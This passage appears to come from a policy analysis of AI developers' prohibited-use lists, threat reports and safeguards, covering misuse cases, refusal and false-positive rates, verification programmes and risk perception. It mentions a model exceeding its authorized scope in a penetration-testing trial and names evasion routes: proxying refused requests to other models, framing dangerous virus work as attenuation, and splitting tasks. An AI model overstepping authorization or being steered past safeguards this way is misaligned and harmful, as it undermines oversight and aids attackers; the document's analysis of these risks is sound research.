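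In the largest fake-news case, a French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude to write political articles for about 70 invented news sites. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. Claude did the work of writers and translators, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response.

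One person, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to do the work of a software team and build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The developer had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the component that compiles a dossier on any phone number. The finished platform runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the development work with Claude but not the surveillance.

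The Malian platform could affect almost every phone user in the country, but it is uncertain how much of that harm would be due to Claude. Intelligence services already buy such systems from commercial vendors. Without Claude, the Malian service might still have obtained one, but paid more or waited longer.

The biology case is the hardest to classify. A researcher in a region that Anthropic doesn't serve spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on how a highly dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Related viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently between people. Research on this adaptation can help health authorities recognize a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also produce the knowledge needed to make a dangerous strain. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher intended harm.

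Filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and mainly clerical, but its description includes study design, which is more than clerical work. In another case, a customer of an unauthorized reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The application concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

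Anthropic's biology cases show that trained scientists in state-linked programmes want these models enough to disguise where they are. Anthropic does not treat the cases as evidence that Claude is about to contribute to a biological attack. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

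### Speed and breadth compared with new exploits

Anthropic argues that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, at every stage of an attack. It considers this a greater risk than AI producing exploits at scale, which it says commentators worry about too much. Most of the break-ins it describes support this view, because they relied on stolen passwords and access keys, unpatched equipment, and phishing. Criminals suspected of links to the ShinyHunters group went from one stolen developer key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another attack, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

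Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organizations defend themselves, reached a similar conclusion from attacks on British organizations, including attacks by people who never use Claude. By November 2026, the NCSC had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It attributed the rise largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. AI's advantages for the attackers were speed, exhaustive searching, quick learning from failure and low cost.

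The NCSC's agreement is good evidence because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of cases. Two other findings are weaker than they look. Anthropic reported in an earlier analysis that all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity fitted categories in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. But those categories are so broad that breaking into a website through a previously unknown flaw falls into the same one as breaking in through a famous flaw. OpenAI (2025) found that the cyber activity it had disrupted followed well-known patterns, but its report dates from October 2025, before the models that can reliably find and exploit unknown flaws.

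Two of Anthropic's own cases suggest that speeding up attacks and finding new exploits can't be sharply separated. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates searched continuously for flaws in security products and network equipment. It confirmed several previously unknown flaws in its own laboratory, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen other possible flaws in one month. A French-speaking activist working alone used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the attack succeeded against at least four sites. Anthropic says no operation depended on an entirely novel technique, but that is true of the activist's operation only if "technique" means a general type of attack rather than a particular flaw.

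Wider statistics also suggest that exploits matter. Attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, according to figures from Verizon's annual data breach report cited by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. That made flaws a more common way in than stolen credentials. The figure doesn't separate unknown flaws from known ones that the victim had failed to patch. For known flaws, the distinction between exploits and speed partly disappears, because an attacker who turns a newly announced flaw into a working attack before most organizations have patched it gains both an exploit and time.

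Records may also undercount new exploits. After an attack, a victim can often recognize a stolen password or an old flaw, but may never learn how the intruder used a previously unknown flaw. Spies have reason to save unknown flaws for important targets, and the Chinese-speaking group kept its working exploits in a private collection.

The timing of the rise in attacks is less clear than the headline suggests. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software repairs had reached record numbers but cyberattacks had not risen comparably. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that, as of 3 November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws AI was uncovering. The NCSC's announcement three weeks later concerned AI-assisted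 attacks, which can increase without an equal increase in all attacks if existing criminals adopt AI tools. In that case, much of the harm from the additional AI-assisted attacks would have occurred anyway.

Speed also doesn't guarantee competence. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and carried on. A researcher at Sysdig, the company that uncovered the attack, thought someone with no ransomware skills could do the same. But the model may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and the attack left the victim's data unrecoverable. Such failures would make it hard to profit from extortion, but the victim still loses the data.

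Anthropic's claim therefore describes the attacks recorded up to late 2026 fairly well, but it is a weaker guide to the next few years. In 2025, the NCSC expected the biggest change to come from AI that helps find flaws and develop exploits. In December 2026, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The attackers in Anthropic's cases did not have the strongest models, so the records cannot show what attackers would do with those models.

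The recorded attacks are closer to OpenAI's High threshold for cyber operations than to its Critical threshold. The High threshold concerns removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, while the Critical threshold concerns exploits for unknown flaws in hardened systems. The attacks also break the usage policies, which prohibit unauthorized access whether the flaw exploited is old or new.

### How many people influence operations reached

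Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. The scale measures how far material spreads, not how many people believe it. Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations.

| Operation | Category | What Anthropic found about its audience |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | One | No real people reached beyond fake accounts and local influencers |
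| LKM Company's news sites | Two | Little visible engagement |
| Election platform in Malaysia | Two | No evidence of spread to real communities |
| Iranian opposition network | Two | Spread through its own media and accounts; genuine engagement unknown |
| Three Iranian state-aligned bodies | Three | Sympathetic channels on several platforms |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Three | Videos on several platforms, but no evidence of a wider audience |
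| Campaign directed from the United Arab Emirates | Three | Activity on several platforms; no confirmed effect on policy |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Four | Daily FM broadcasts, repeated on Telegram and by local news outlets |
| Russian state media | Not rated | One matching post had about 2,000 views; at least one text went on air |

The operations with the widest genuine reach already had a broadcaster. This agrees with OpenAI's findings. Michigan Public (May 2024) reported that the operations in OpenAI's first threat report had gained no significant following. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting accounts appeared to affect engagement more than the use of AI-generated content did.

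Influence operators seem to understand this, since some try to use someone else's audience or reputation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation, probably Chinese, that used invented American and immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who was already criticizing the United States. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted a self-described community of experts based in Israel.

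This does not contradict the persuasion experiments, because their participants had already agreed to talk to a model. An article that only 50 people read would persuade very few people even if a model made it twice as persuasive.

Reach is a poor measure, however, when an operation targets a few people. The Iranian opposition network had an AI agent copy a real activist's style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and hold live political conversations with his contacts while posing as him. To Anthropic's knowledge, the contacts did not know they were talking to an AI. Some of them were inside Iran, where contact with an opposition group can be dangerous. The campaign directed from the Emirates wrote testimony for two speakers at the United Nations Human Rights Council, where a small audience can matter a great deal.

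All nine operations involved deceiving people about who was speaking or what was true, so the developers' existing rules cover them. But this is weak evidence about whether those rules leave a dangerous gap, because Anthropic's investigators look for influence operations, which the company defines as efforts to deceive, distort or covertly influence. The report would not include a campaign that openly used a model to make unusually persuasive, accurate arguments, even if it convinced many people.

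### Fraud, sexual imagery and incident counts

Fraud reaches far more people directly than most of the recorded influence operations seem to have. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run the personas on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent roughly 2.36 million messages. Users bought coins in the app to pay for further conversation. The studio also hired real people for tasks Claude could not do, such as live video calls, and mixed them in at about one person for every three AI personas.

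Anthropic gives no figure for the money lost. If the 25,000 people had spent an average of $20, a number assumed here for illustration, the studio would have taken $500,000 in two weeks, or $13 million over a year at that rate. Romance scams existed long before language models, so some of that would have been lost anyway. The model let the studio keep thousands of conversations going without thousands of employees, but it was only part of the scheme. In a romance scam that OpenAI described in February, targeted advertising on social media appeared to be a key driver of engagement.

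Sexual images of real people made without their consent are missing from Anthropic's seven areas because Claude doesn't generate images. Anthropic's records would contain few such cases however common or harmful they were. Many of the tools that make these images are open-weight models, so no report by a developer of text models can confirm or refute Kapoor and colleagues' judgement that open models add considerable risk for this kind of misuse.

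Incident databases cover a wider range of products and developers. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, draws largely on news reports and groups reports about the same event into one incident. Counting its entries by type of harm would show which harms reach the news but would be a poor way to rank them. The dating apps, which affected at least 25,000 people, could count as one incident, and so could a fake sexual image of one celebrity. Victims of sexual imagery and romance fraud often have reasons to keep quiet, while a fake video of a president gets attention within hours. A rise in entries may reflect more harm, more journalists covering AI, or both.

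A better count would record the number of victims, the loss to each, and whether the offender could have done the same without AI. Marginal harm depends on the last item, which news reports are least likely to contain.

### What developers can see and what they publish

Developers see only what happens on their own services, and often only part of that. Anthropic can see someone write a fake news article but has to rely on outside research to learn who read it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and may involve several AI models. One reseller in Anthropic's biology cases built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. The reseller also accessed Claude through a service that kept no record of the content. Each developer in such a case would see only part of the activity, and the most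 dangerous requests might go to the company that investigated least.

The records probably overrepresent careless attackers and understate what skilled ones do, because people who make mistakes are easier to catch. One of the suspected ShinyHunters criminals exposed his own server's address. The Iranian state-aligned operators hid their location with foreign phone numbers but then repeatedly told Claude where they worked. A careful attacker who splits a task into innocent-looking pieces or downloads an open model is much less likely to appear in any report.

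The misuse a company finds also depends on where it looks. Anthropic investigated the radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who study the Russian military company Wagner, and the Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. Anthropic had not reported on conventional weapons before September 2026, and recently introduced filters designed to detect weapons work. If the next report contains more weapons cases, better detection may be the reason.

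Developers then choose which cases to publish. Favoring novel cases makes misuse look more sophisticated than it usually is and leaves out the routine fraud and harassment that may do more total harm. Commercial interests may also influence the choice. Anthropic devotes a long section to seven Chinese companies that copied its models. Alibaba's campaign involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Copied models may lack the original's safeguards, but copying also helps Anthropic's competitors, so the company has a reason to publicize it regardless of the danger to others.

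Outside sources support some of the cases. Microsoft described part of the Russian espionage campaign in July 2026, and journalists had already investigated the company apparently behind one of the surveillance platforms. Outsiders cannot check the biology cases this way because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect the scientists.

Enforcement affects how much harm is recorded. Anthropic stopped several influence operations before they could build an audience, so their small reach is partly a result of its intervention. If a developer took that small reach as proof that influence operations are harmless and stopped looking for them, later operations could do more harm.

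### What the records imply for the lists

The records support prohibiting frequent harms even when each one is small. Fraud, fake accounts and unauthorized intrusion all appear repeatedly, with identifiable victims, and models clearly let fewer people do more of each. A safety framework that covers only catastrophes would miss most of this harm, so it makes sense for the list of prohibited uses to be much longer than the list of dangerous capabilities.

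Surveillance and conventional weapons are the clearest examples of recorded dangers that the safety frameworks leave out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set no capability thresholds for either. Besides the Malian platform, Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to develop missile guidance. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. A single rocket falls far below the frameworks' definitions of catastrophe, but it is a good reason to prohibit such use and can also be a reason for new tests. Alongside the threat report, Anthropic developed evaluations of how well models can locate people from fragments of information and engineer conventional weapons, and found that models were consistently improving at both.

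For rare catastrophes, a record with no cases is almost no evidence of safety. Righetti estimates the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% with more capable AI. The chance of a decade without one would be 98.5% at the lower rate and 90.4% at the higher rate, so that record would barely help anyone tell which rate was correct. At the higher rate, it would take about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such epidemic, and a rule introduced after it would come too late to protect its victims.

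Early steps towards a catastrophe are more common than catastrophes, and they leave records. Anthropic's biology cases are useful for this reason, although none involved a known plan to hurt anyone. They suggest that trained scientists in state-supported programmes seek advanced help, not only the novices for whom developers designed many of their biological safeguards. These scientists may describe their work as defensive, and may believe it. Because nobody outside the programme knows whether the aim is a weapon, Anthropic's rule on modifying biological agents, which does not include motive, is easier to apply to such work than OpenAI's or Google's rules.

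## How strongly each prohibition is enforced

Developers could defend their long, mixed lists of prohibited uses as legal catch-alls, which let them close an account over anything listed. They could argue that an extra line takes almost no effort to add, and that they reserve their expensive safeguards for the gravest dangers. It would then hardly matter that Google's list puts spam and malware in the same item. Outsiders can partly check this defence, because OpenAI and Anthropic describe where they use several of their safeguards.

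Companies enforce their prohibitions with several layers of safeguards. They train models to refuse certain requests. Classifiers, which are separate automated systems, check requests and answers in real time and can block them. Companies also look for patterns across an account's activity and may then warn, limit or ban the user. For some sensitive work, they ask users to prove who they are. Classifiers and identity checks take more computing power and staff time than adding a line to a policy, and they interrupt more legitimate work.

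### Which safeguards apply to each domain

The table compares GPT-6 Astra, as described in OpenAI's system card, with Claude Fable 5, as described in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

| Safeguard | Cyber operations | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal, tested on Astra with hostile prompts | 91.5% refused | 97.3% refused (high risk) and 98.2% (severe) | Not a category in these tests |
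| Real-time misuse classifiers, Astra | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Real-time classifiers, Fable 5 | Yes, with a weaker model answering instead | Yes, with a weaker model answering instead | None listed |
| Monitoring and account bans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wider access for verified users | Both companies | Both companies | None listed |

Developers concentrate their resource-intensive safeguards on biology and cyber operations. At Anthropic, these safeguards match the models' abilities more closely than the company's scaling policy does, since Anthropic has strong cyber classifiers but the policy has no cyber threshold.

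Anthropic also adjusts its safeguards by model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 has biology safeguards similar to the older Opus 4.8's because Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so its classifiers pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic therefore enforces the same usage policy quite differently on the two models for users such as virologists.

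Developers enforce their rules on persuasion mainly by finding and closing accounts, as Anthropic did with the influence operations described in its threat report. A real-time filter on political writing would interrupt many ordinary users, much as Anthropic's former ban on political content did. But account bans do little to limit open, truthful persuasion, because it breaks few rules. Persuasion has the best experimental evidence of uplift and the fewest safeguards. This makes sense only if its worst outcomes are much less severe than an epidemic or a major cyberattack.

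Fable also uses a weaker model for some tasks that no prohibition covers. These are a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models, including work on large-scale training systems and chip design. This safeguard is based on the capability threshold rather than the list of prohibited uses.

Fable blocks attempts to extract its reasoning instead of passing them to another model. Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons to prevent copying, so the strictness of a safeguard does not reflect only the danger to the public.

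### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, after an early assessment that the model might reach the Critical threshold for cyber operations. It also tested how well training alone had taught Astra to refuse. For this test, OpenAI switched off its production classifiers and gave Astra prompts that other AI models had written to get harmful help from earlier GPT models.

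| Type of request | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |

The share of cyber prompts that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because the prompts targeted its predecessors' weaknesses. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognize familiar attacks. The percentages do not describe ordinary traffic. They also do not measure the share of attackers stopped, because an attacker can try again, and other safeguards may catch attackers whom training does not stop.

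Astra's refusal rates don't correspond to its capability ratings. OpenAI rates the model Critical only in cyber, which has the lowest refusal rate of the five domains. The prompts may have differed in difficulty, and the line between acceptable and forbidden cyber work is probably harder to learn. Violence has no capability threshold, yet Astra refuses violent requests about as reliably as biological ones. A developer that has a method for training refusals can apparently extend it to other subjects fairly easily.

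The real-time misuse classifiers are more selective. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cyber operations. If it does, a slower model examines the content and blocks answers that are too risky. It blocks some work that Astra's training would permit, such as large-scale searches for software flaws by users outside OpenAI's trusted-access programme, or help with a failing experiment on a respiratory virus.

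OpenAI also varies the limits by account. When OpenAI considers an account higher risk, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally do, and the monitoring uses more of the user's history. OpenAI can also restrict the account's access to advanced features, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or impose a ban.

One part of OpenAI's automated search for weaknesses in the cyber and biology safeguards used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. The search found some new ways to get help with exploits, which OpenAI then addressed. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. These results are encouraging for a model this capable, but they cannot rule out undiscovered weaknesses.

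The protections also hinder legitimate users. At launch, OpenAI expected them to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" and warned that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

### Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 was the first publicly available model based on Anthropic's top-tier Mythos 5, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. When one of its classifiers detects a risky request, the system usually passes it to an older or less capable Claude model and notifies the user. Biology requests go to Opus 5, and offensive cyber requests go to Opus 4.8.

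This arrangement makes false alarms less disruptive, since a student whose harmless question triggers the classifier may still get a good answer. It also withholds only the additional help Fable could give, which is what matters for marginal harm. But its safety depends on the weaker model. Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application described in Anthropic's threat report, so a request that falls back to it still reaches a capable assistant.

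For cyber operations, Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four groups of requests:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
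| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, investigating an attack | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic admits that defenders sometimes use techniques from the prohibited group too. It forbids these techniques because they help attackers far more than defenders and can do great damage. Anthropic gives no numbers for this judgement about marginal harm.

Under the rule on finding vulnerabilities, Fable should not find flaws that other widely available models would miss, but it may find those that they can already find. The range of flaws it may find will therefore grow as rival models improve. This rule is reasonable for a single developer, since refusing to find a flaw that any competing model would find mostly hurts defenders. But if every developer followed it, each could loosen its safeguards in response to the others.

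### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Suppose a hospital uses a freely available program to share medical scans between departments. A security engineer there gives a model the program's source code and asks it to find any flaw that would let an outsider log in without a password, so that she can fix it. A criminal who wants to steal the scans and demand a ransom downloads the same code and makes the same request, word for word.

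The correct answer is the same for the engineer and the criminal. Both companies' policies permit the engineer's work and forbid the criminal's, but the model cannot determine from the request which of them is asking. A better classifier would not help, because the request does not contain the information it needs. Asking the user to explain would not help much either, since the criminal can give the same explanation as the engineer.

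The developer can't reliably tell the engineer from the criminal by what each asks for next. The engineer needs a repair and the criminal needs a working exploit, but defenders often build exploits too, to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix urgently. Answering everyone helps the criminal, while refusing everyone leaves the hospital with the flaw, which the criminal may find with another tool. The remaining option is to find out who the user is.

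### Moving the line from the use to the user

Both companies now offer programmes that loosen the cyber safeguards for people they have vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, describes three tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two.

| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals |
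| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users each |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work on general models with fewer cyber blocks | Organizations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced research with models trained for security work | Organizations and individuals |

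Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Testing firms that want Red Team Access must also provide evidence of their profession, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. OpenAI uses identity checks, legal declarations and monitoring, and it has required individual members to use hardware security keys since September 2026.

Access makes a large difference to what the same model will do. In OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue raised the share of exploit-building tasks that Astra completed from 2.4% to 92%, and the share of simulated attack exercises from 7.4% to 76.9%. Under these programmes, the security engineer in the example could get both the flaw and a proof that it works, while an unverified user who sent the same request would usually get no exploit.

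Verified users still can't use the models for everything. In a separate test of advanced cyber work, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests with Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI earlier gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same test, it completed 1.5% in its ordinary form and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized version available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95%. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and several other activities in every tier, and its usage policy still applies in full.

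The biology programmes are narrower than the cyber programmes. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organizations more permissive safeguards for their own research, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research also serves vetted organizations. Neither appears to admit individuals in the way the cyber programmes do. This excludes independent scientists, but it fits the threat, because a single successful biological attack could be far worse than a cyberattack and an institution can supervise its researchers.

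Verification establishes who someone is, which is only indirect evidence of what they intend. A verified employee may turn against an employer, and a thief may take over a verified account, a risk that OpenAI includes in its own threat model. Even when a user is authorized, the model may exceed the limits of that authorization, as the penetration-testing trial showed. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026) presents a new model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI initially released the model only to a small number of approved customers.

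The checks also take time and favour established organizations. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Some recorded break-ins took only hours, so a company that applies after an attack begins will probably get access too late. Small testing firms without a recognized accreditation need at least a year of business registration and two certified testers. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government, so the government can influence who may use the model to test another country's power grid.

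### Wrongly blocked researchers and defenders

Complaints about blocked work come from both fields. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. pharmaphorum described a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would redirect questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The penetration-testing trial used a small open-weight model partly because the model rarely interrupted authorized work. If many defenders make the same choice, they will have weaker tools than the safeguards' designers intended them to have.

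Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The company defended the decision in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), arguing that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In Anthropic's tests, an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The new classifier was designed to keep catching harmful and dual-use research, so most of the blocks it removed were presumably on harmless questions about symptoms, test results or schoolwork.

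Professional biologists gained less because Fable still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left it unsuitable for drug development. A classifier that blocked hazardous steps in research would also block medicines that depend on them, as Anthropic's own examples show. Scientists have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

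Safeguards seem to block a larger share of harmless requests (a higher false-positive rate) for cyber operations than for biology. Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifiers block before the model answers, but not for those that its cyber classifiers block. It explains that biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, but does not give the rates.

OpenAI has published figures for Astra's biology safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also wrongly refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. OpenAI's own test of the model without its classifiers found a smaller increase in wrongful refusals, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

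Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 biology requests are harmful. At SecureBio's rates, Astra would stop about 17 more harmful requests than its predecessor and wrongly refuse about 3,700 more harmless ones. That is roughly 220 more wrong refusals for each additional harmful request stopped. If each wrong refusal wasted $20 of someone's time, stopping one more harmful request would cost about $4,400.

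If a weapon would cause $10 billion in losses, stopping the request is worth that price as long as it lowers the chance of an attack by more than about one in two million. For a scam that takes $2,000, a filter with the same error rates would cost more than it saved, even if every stopped request prevented a scam. The strongest argument for a broad list with uneven enforcement is that a rule can be worth writing even when a strict filter for it would do more harm than good. The $20 figure is a low estimate of the cost of a refusal, however, because one that delays a new medicine could cost far more.

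A broadly worded policy can also deter useful work even if no filter enforces it, because researchers who fear losing their accounts may avoid tests that the developer would not have punished. Klyman cites research on seven major developers' policies, which found that none had a comprehensive exemption for researchers who test models for safety problems. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work.

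### Licences that nobody can police

The defence of broad lists depends on developers being able to add safeguards where the written prohibitions are not enough. For open-weight models, most of those safeguards are unavailable after release. The developer can train a model to refuse prohibited requests before publishing it, but can't ensure that later versions will still refuse. It also can't run classifiers or watch for suspicious patterns on other people's computers, and those users have no account with the developer that it could close.

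The licence is the only remaining means of enforcement. To enforce it against someone who misuses the model, the developer would have to learn of the misuse, establish that its model was involved, identify the person and sue. Klyman noted in 2024 that nobody had tested the legality of enforcing the restrictions in Responsible AI Licenses, a family of licences that forbid certain uses, and that few people would be paid to enforce them. A company with assets and a reputation may obey such a licence anyway, but an extortionist who already risks prison has little reason to care about breaching a contract.

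The developer's most important decision about these models is which abilities to publish, and a long list of prohibited uses cannot make up for a mistake made before release. Open models also limit what safeguards on closed ones can achieve, because an attacker who is refused can download the best open model instead. The NCSC's findings on cheap open models suggest that some attackers have already switched or never needed the closed ones. Strict safeguards on a closed model therefore prevent the most harm when its abilities clearly exceed those of open ones.

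### What developers disclose about enforcement

Stanford researchers examined ten leading companies for the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which assesses how much AI developers disclose. Klyman reports that all ten published their prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Those figures are three years old and are now a poor guide to biology and cyber operations, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since described their safeguards in those two domains in considerable detail.

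Legal requirements have done little to close the gap. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but it doesn't require them to enforce those policies. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services go further by requiring providers to act against users' illegal activity by issuing warnings, limiting functions or suspending the service.

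Anthropic's usage policy states that the company may warn users or throttle, limit, suspend or end their access, and OpenAI's system card describes similar penalties. Neither document gives the number of accounts banned for cyber operations, biology or persuasion. The threat reports cover only selected cases, so they don't provide these totals either.

If a company reported a thousand bans for fraud and two for biology, the difference might reflect the number of offenders, the quality of detection or the company's priorities. Ban counts would be more informative alongside the number of requests blocked in each category and the share of bans reversed on appeal. For rules outside biology and cyber operations, such as OpenAI's prohibitions on gambling and academic dishonesty, even a count alone would help outsiders tell whether the company enforces them at all.

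## How public concern shapes prohibitions

Public concern may explain why usage policies contain so many rules that don't match any dangerous capability. A developer that wants to reassure customers, journalists and politicians has reason to forbid whatever worries them, including uses where its models would add little harm.

Worry about a hazard is often a poor guide to how many people it kills. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes research in which college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' judgements closely followed the number of deaths per year, but other people's also depended on dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards evoked dread when they seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic or unfair in whom they hurt, and were unfamiliar when they were new, invisible,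 poorly understood or slow to take effect. The more dread a hazard evoked, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it.

These findings suggest that a strange or frightening use of AI will attract more concern than an ordinary scam that costs its victims just as much. They do not imply that public concern always draws attention away from catastrophes, since an engineered epidemic is both dreadful and unfamiliar.

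Concern can also grow without new evidence. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who know little about a subject may reasonably take others' belief in an alarming claim as information and repeat the claim. Some who doubt it keep quiet or go along with it to avoid disapproval. As the claim becomes more common in public discussion, examples come to mind more easily and more people believe it. Activists, companies, officials and journalists sometimes try to start such a cascade to advance a cause.

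Kuran and Sunstein count the alarm over Love Canal, a New York neighbourhood built around a chemical dump, among the costly errors that cascades have produced. They propose better protecting civil servants from public pressure and giving the public an accessible database of scientific findings on risk. But they accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. A concern that spread through a cascade may still be correct.

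### The EPA's comparison of 1987

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once compared its priorities with expert and public rankings of risk. About 75 EPA managers and experts assessed 31 environmental problems for the agency's report *Unfinished Business* (February 1987). In EPA Journal (1987), Frederick Allen, a member of the group, compared their rankings with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986.

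| Problem | Public concern | EPA experts' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | High (1st of 15) | Medium to low |
| Chemical plant accidents | High (3rd) | Medium to low |
| Outdoor air pollution | High (4th) | High to medium |
| Indoor air pollution | Low (10th) | High for health |
| Chemicals in consumer products | Low (11th) | High for health |
| Global warming | Low (15th) | High for ecology and welfare |

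The EPA's priorities and legal powers matched public opinion more closely than its experts' estimates. This could be an expensive mistake, since Americans were spending about $100 billion a year on protecting the environment by 1990, according to the EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990).

However, the experts had assessed the risk that remained under existing controls. RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, pointed out in its summary of the report that a problem could rank low because the agency was already spending heavily on it. Moving the money elsewhere might have raised the risk again.

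The public's answers were also more discerning than the ranking suggests. In the polls, 76% of people called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 16% thought they lived close enough to toxic waste for it to threaten their health. Most were therefore worried about something other than danger to themselves. In the same issue of EPA Journal, Terry Davies of the Conservation Foundation cited the view that Americans had come to regard pollution as morally wrong as well as harmful. Someone who thinks pollution is morally wrong can consistently want a strict rule against a pollutant that kills few people.

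### What the public and experts fear from AI

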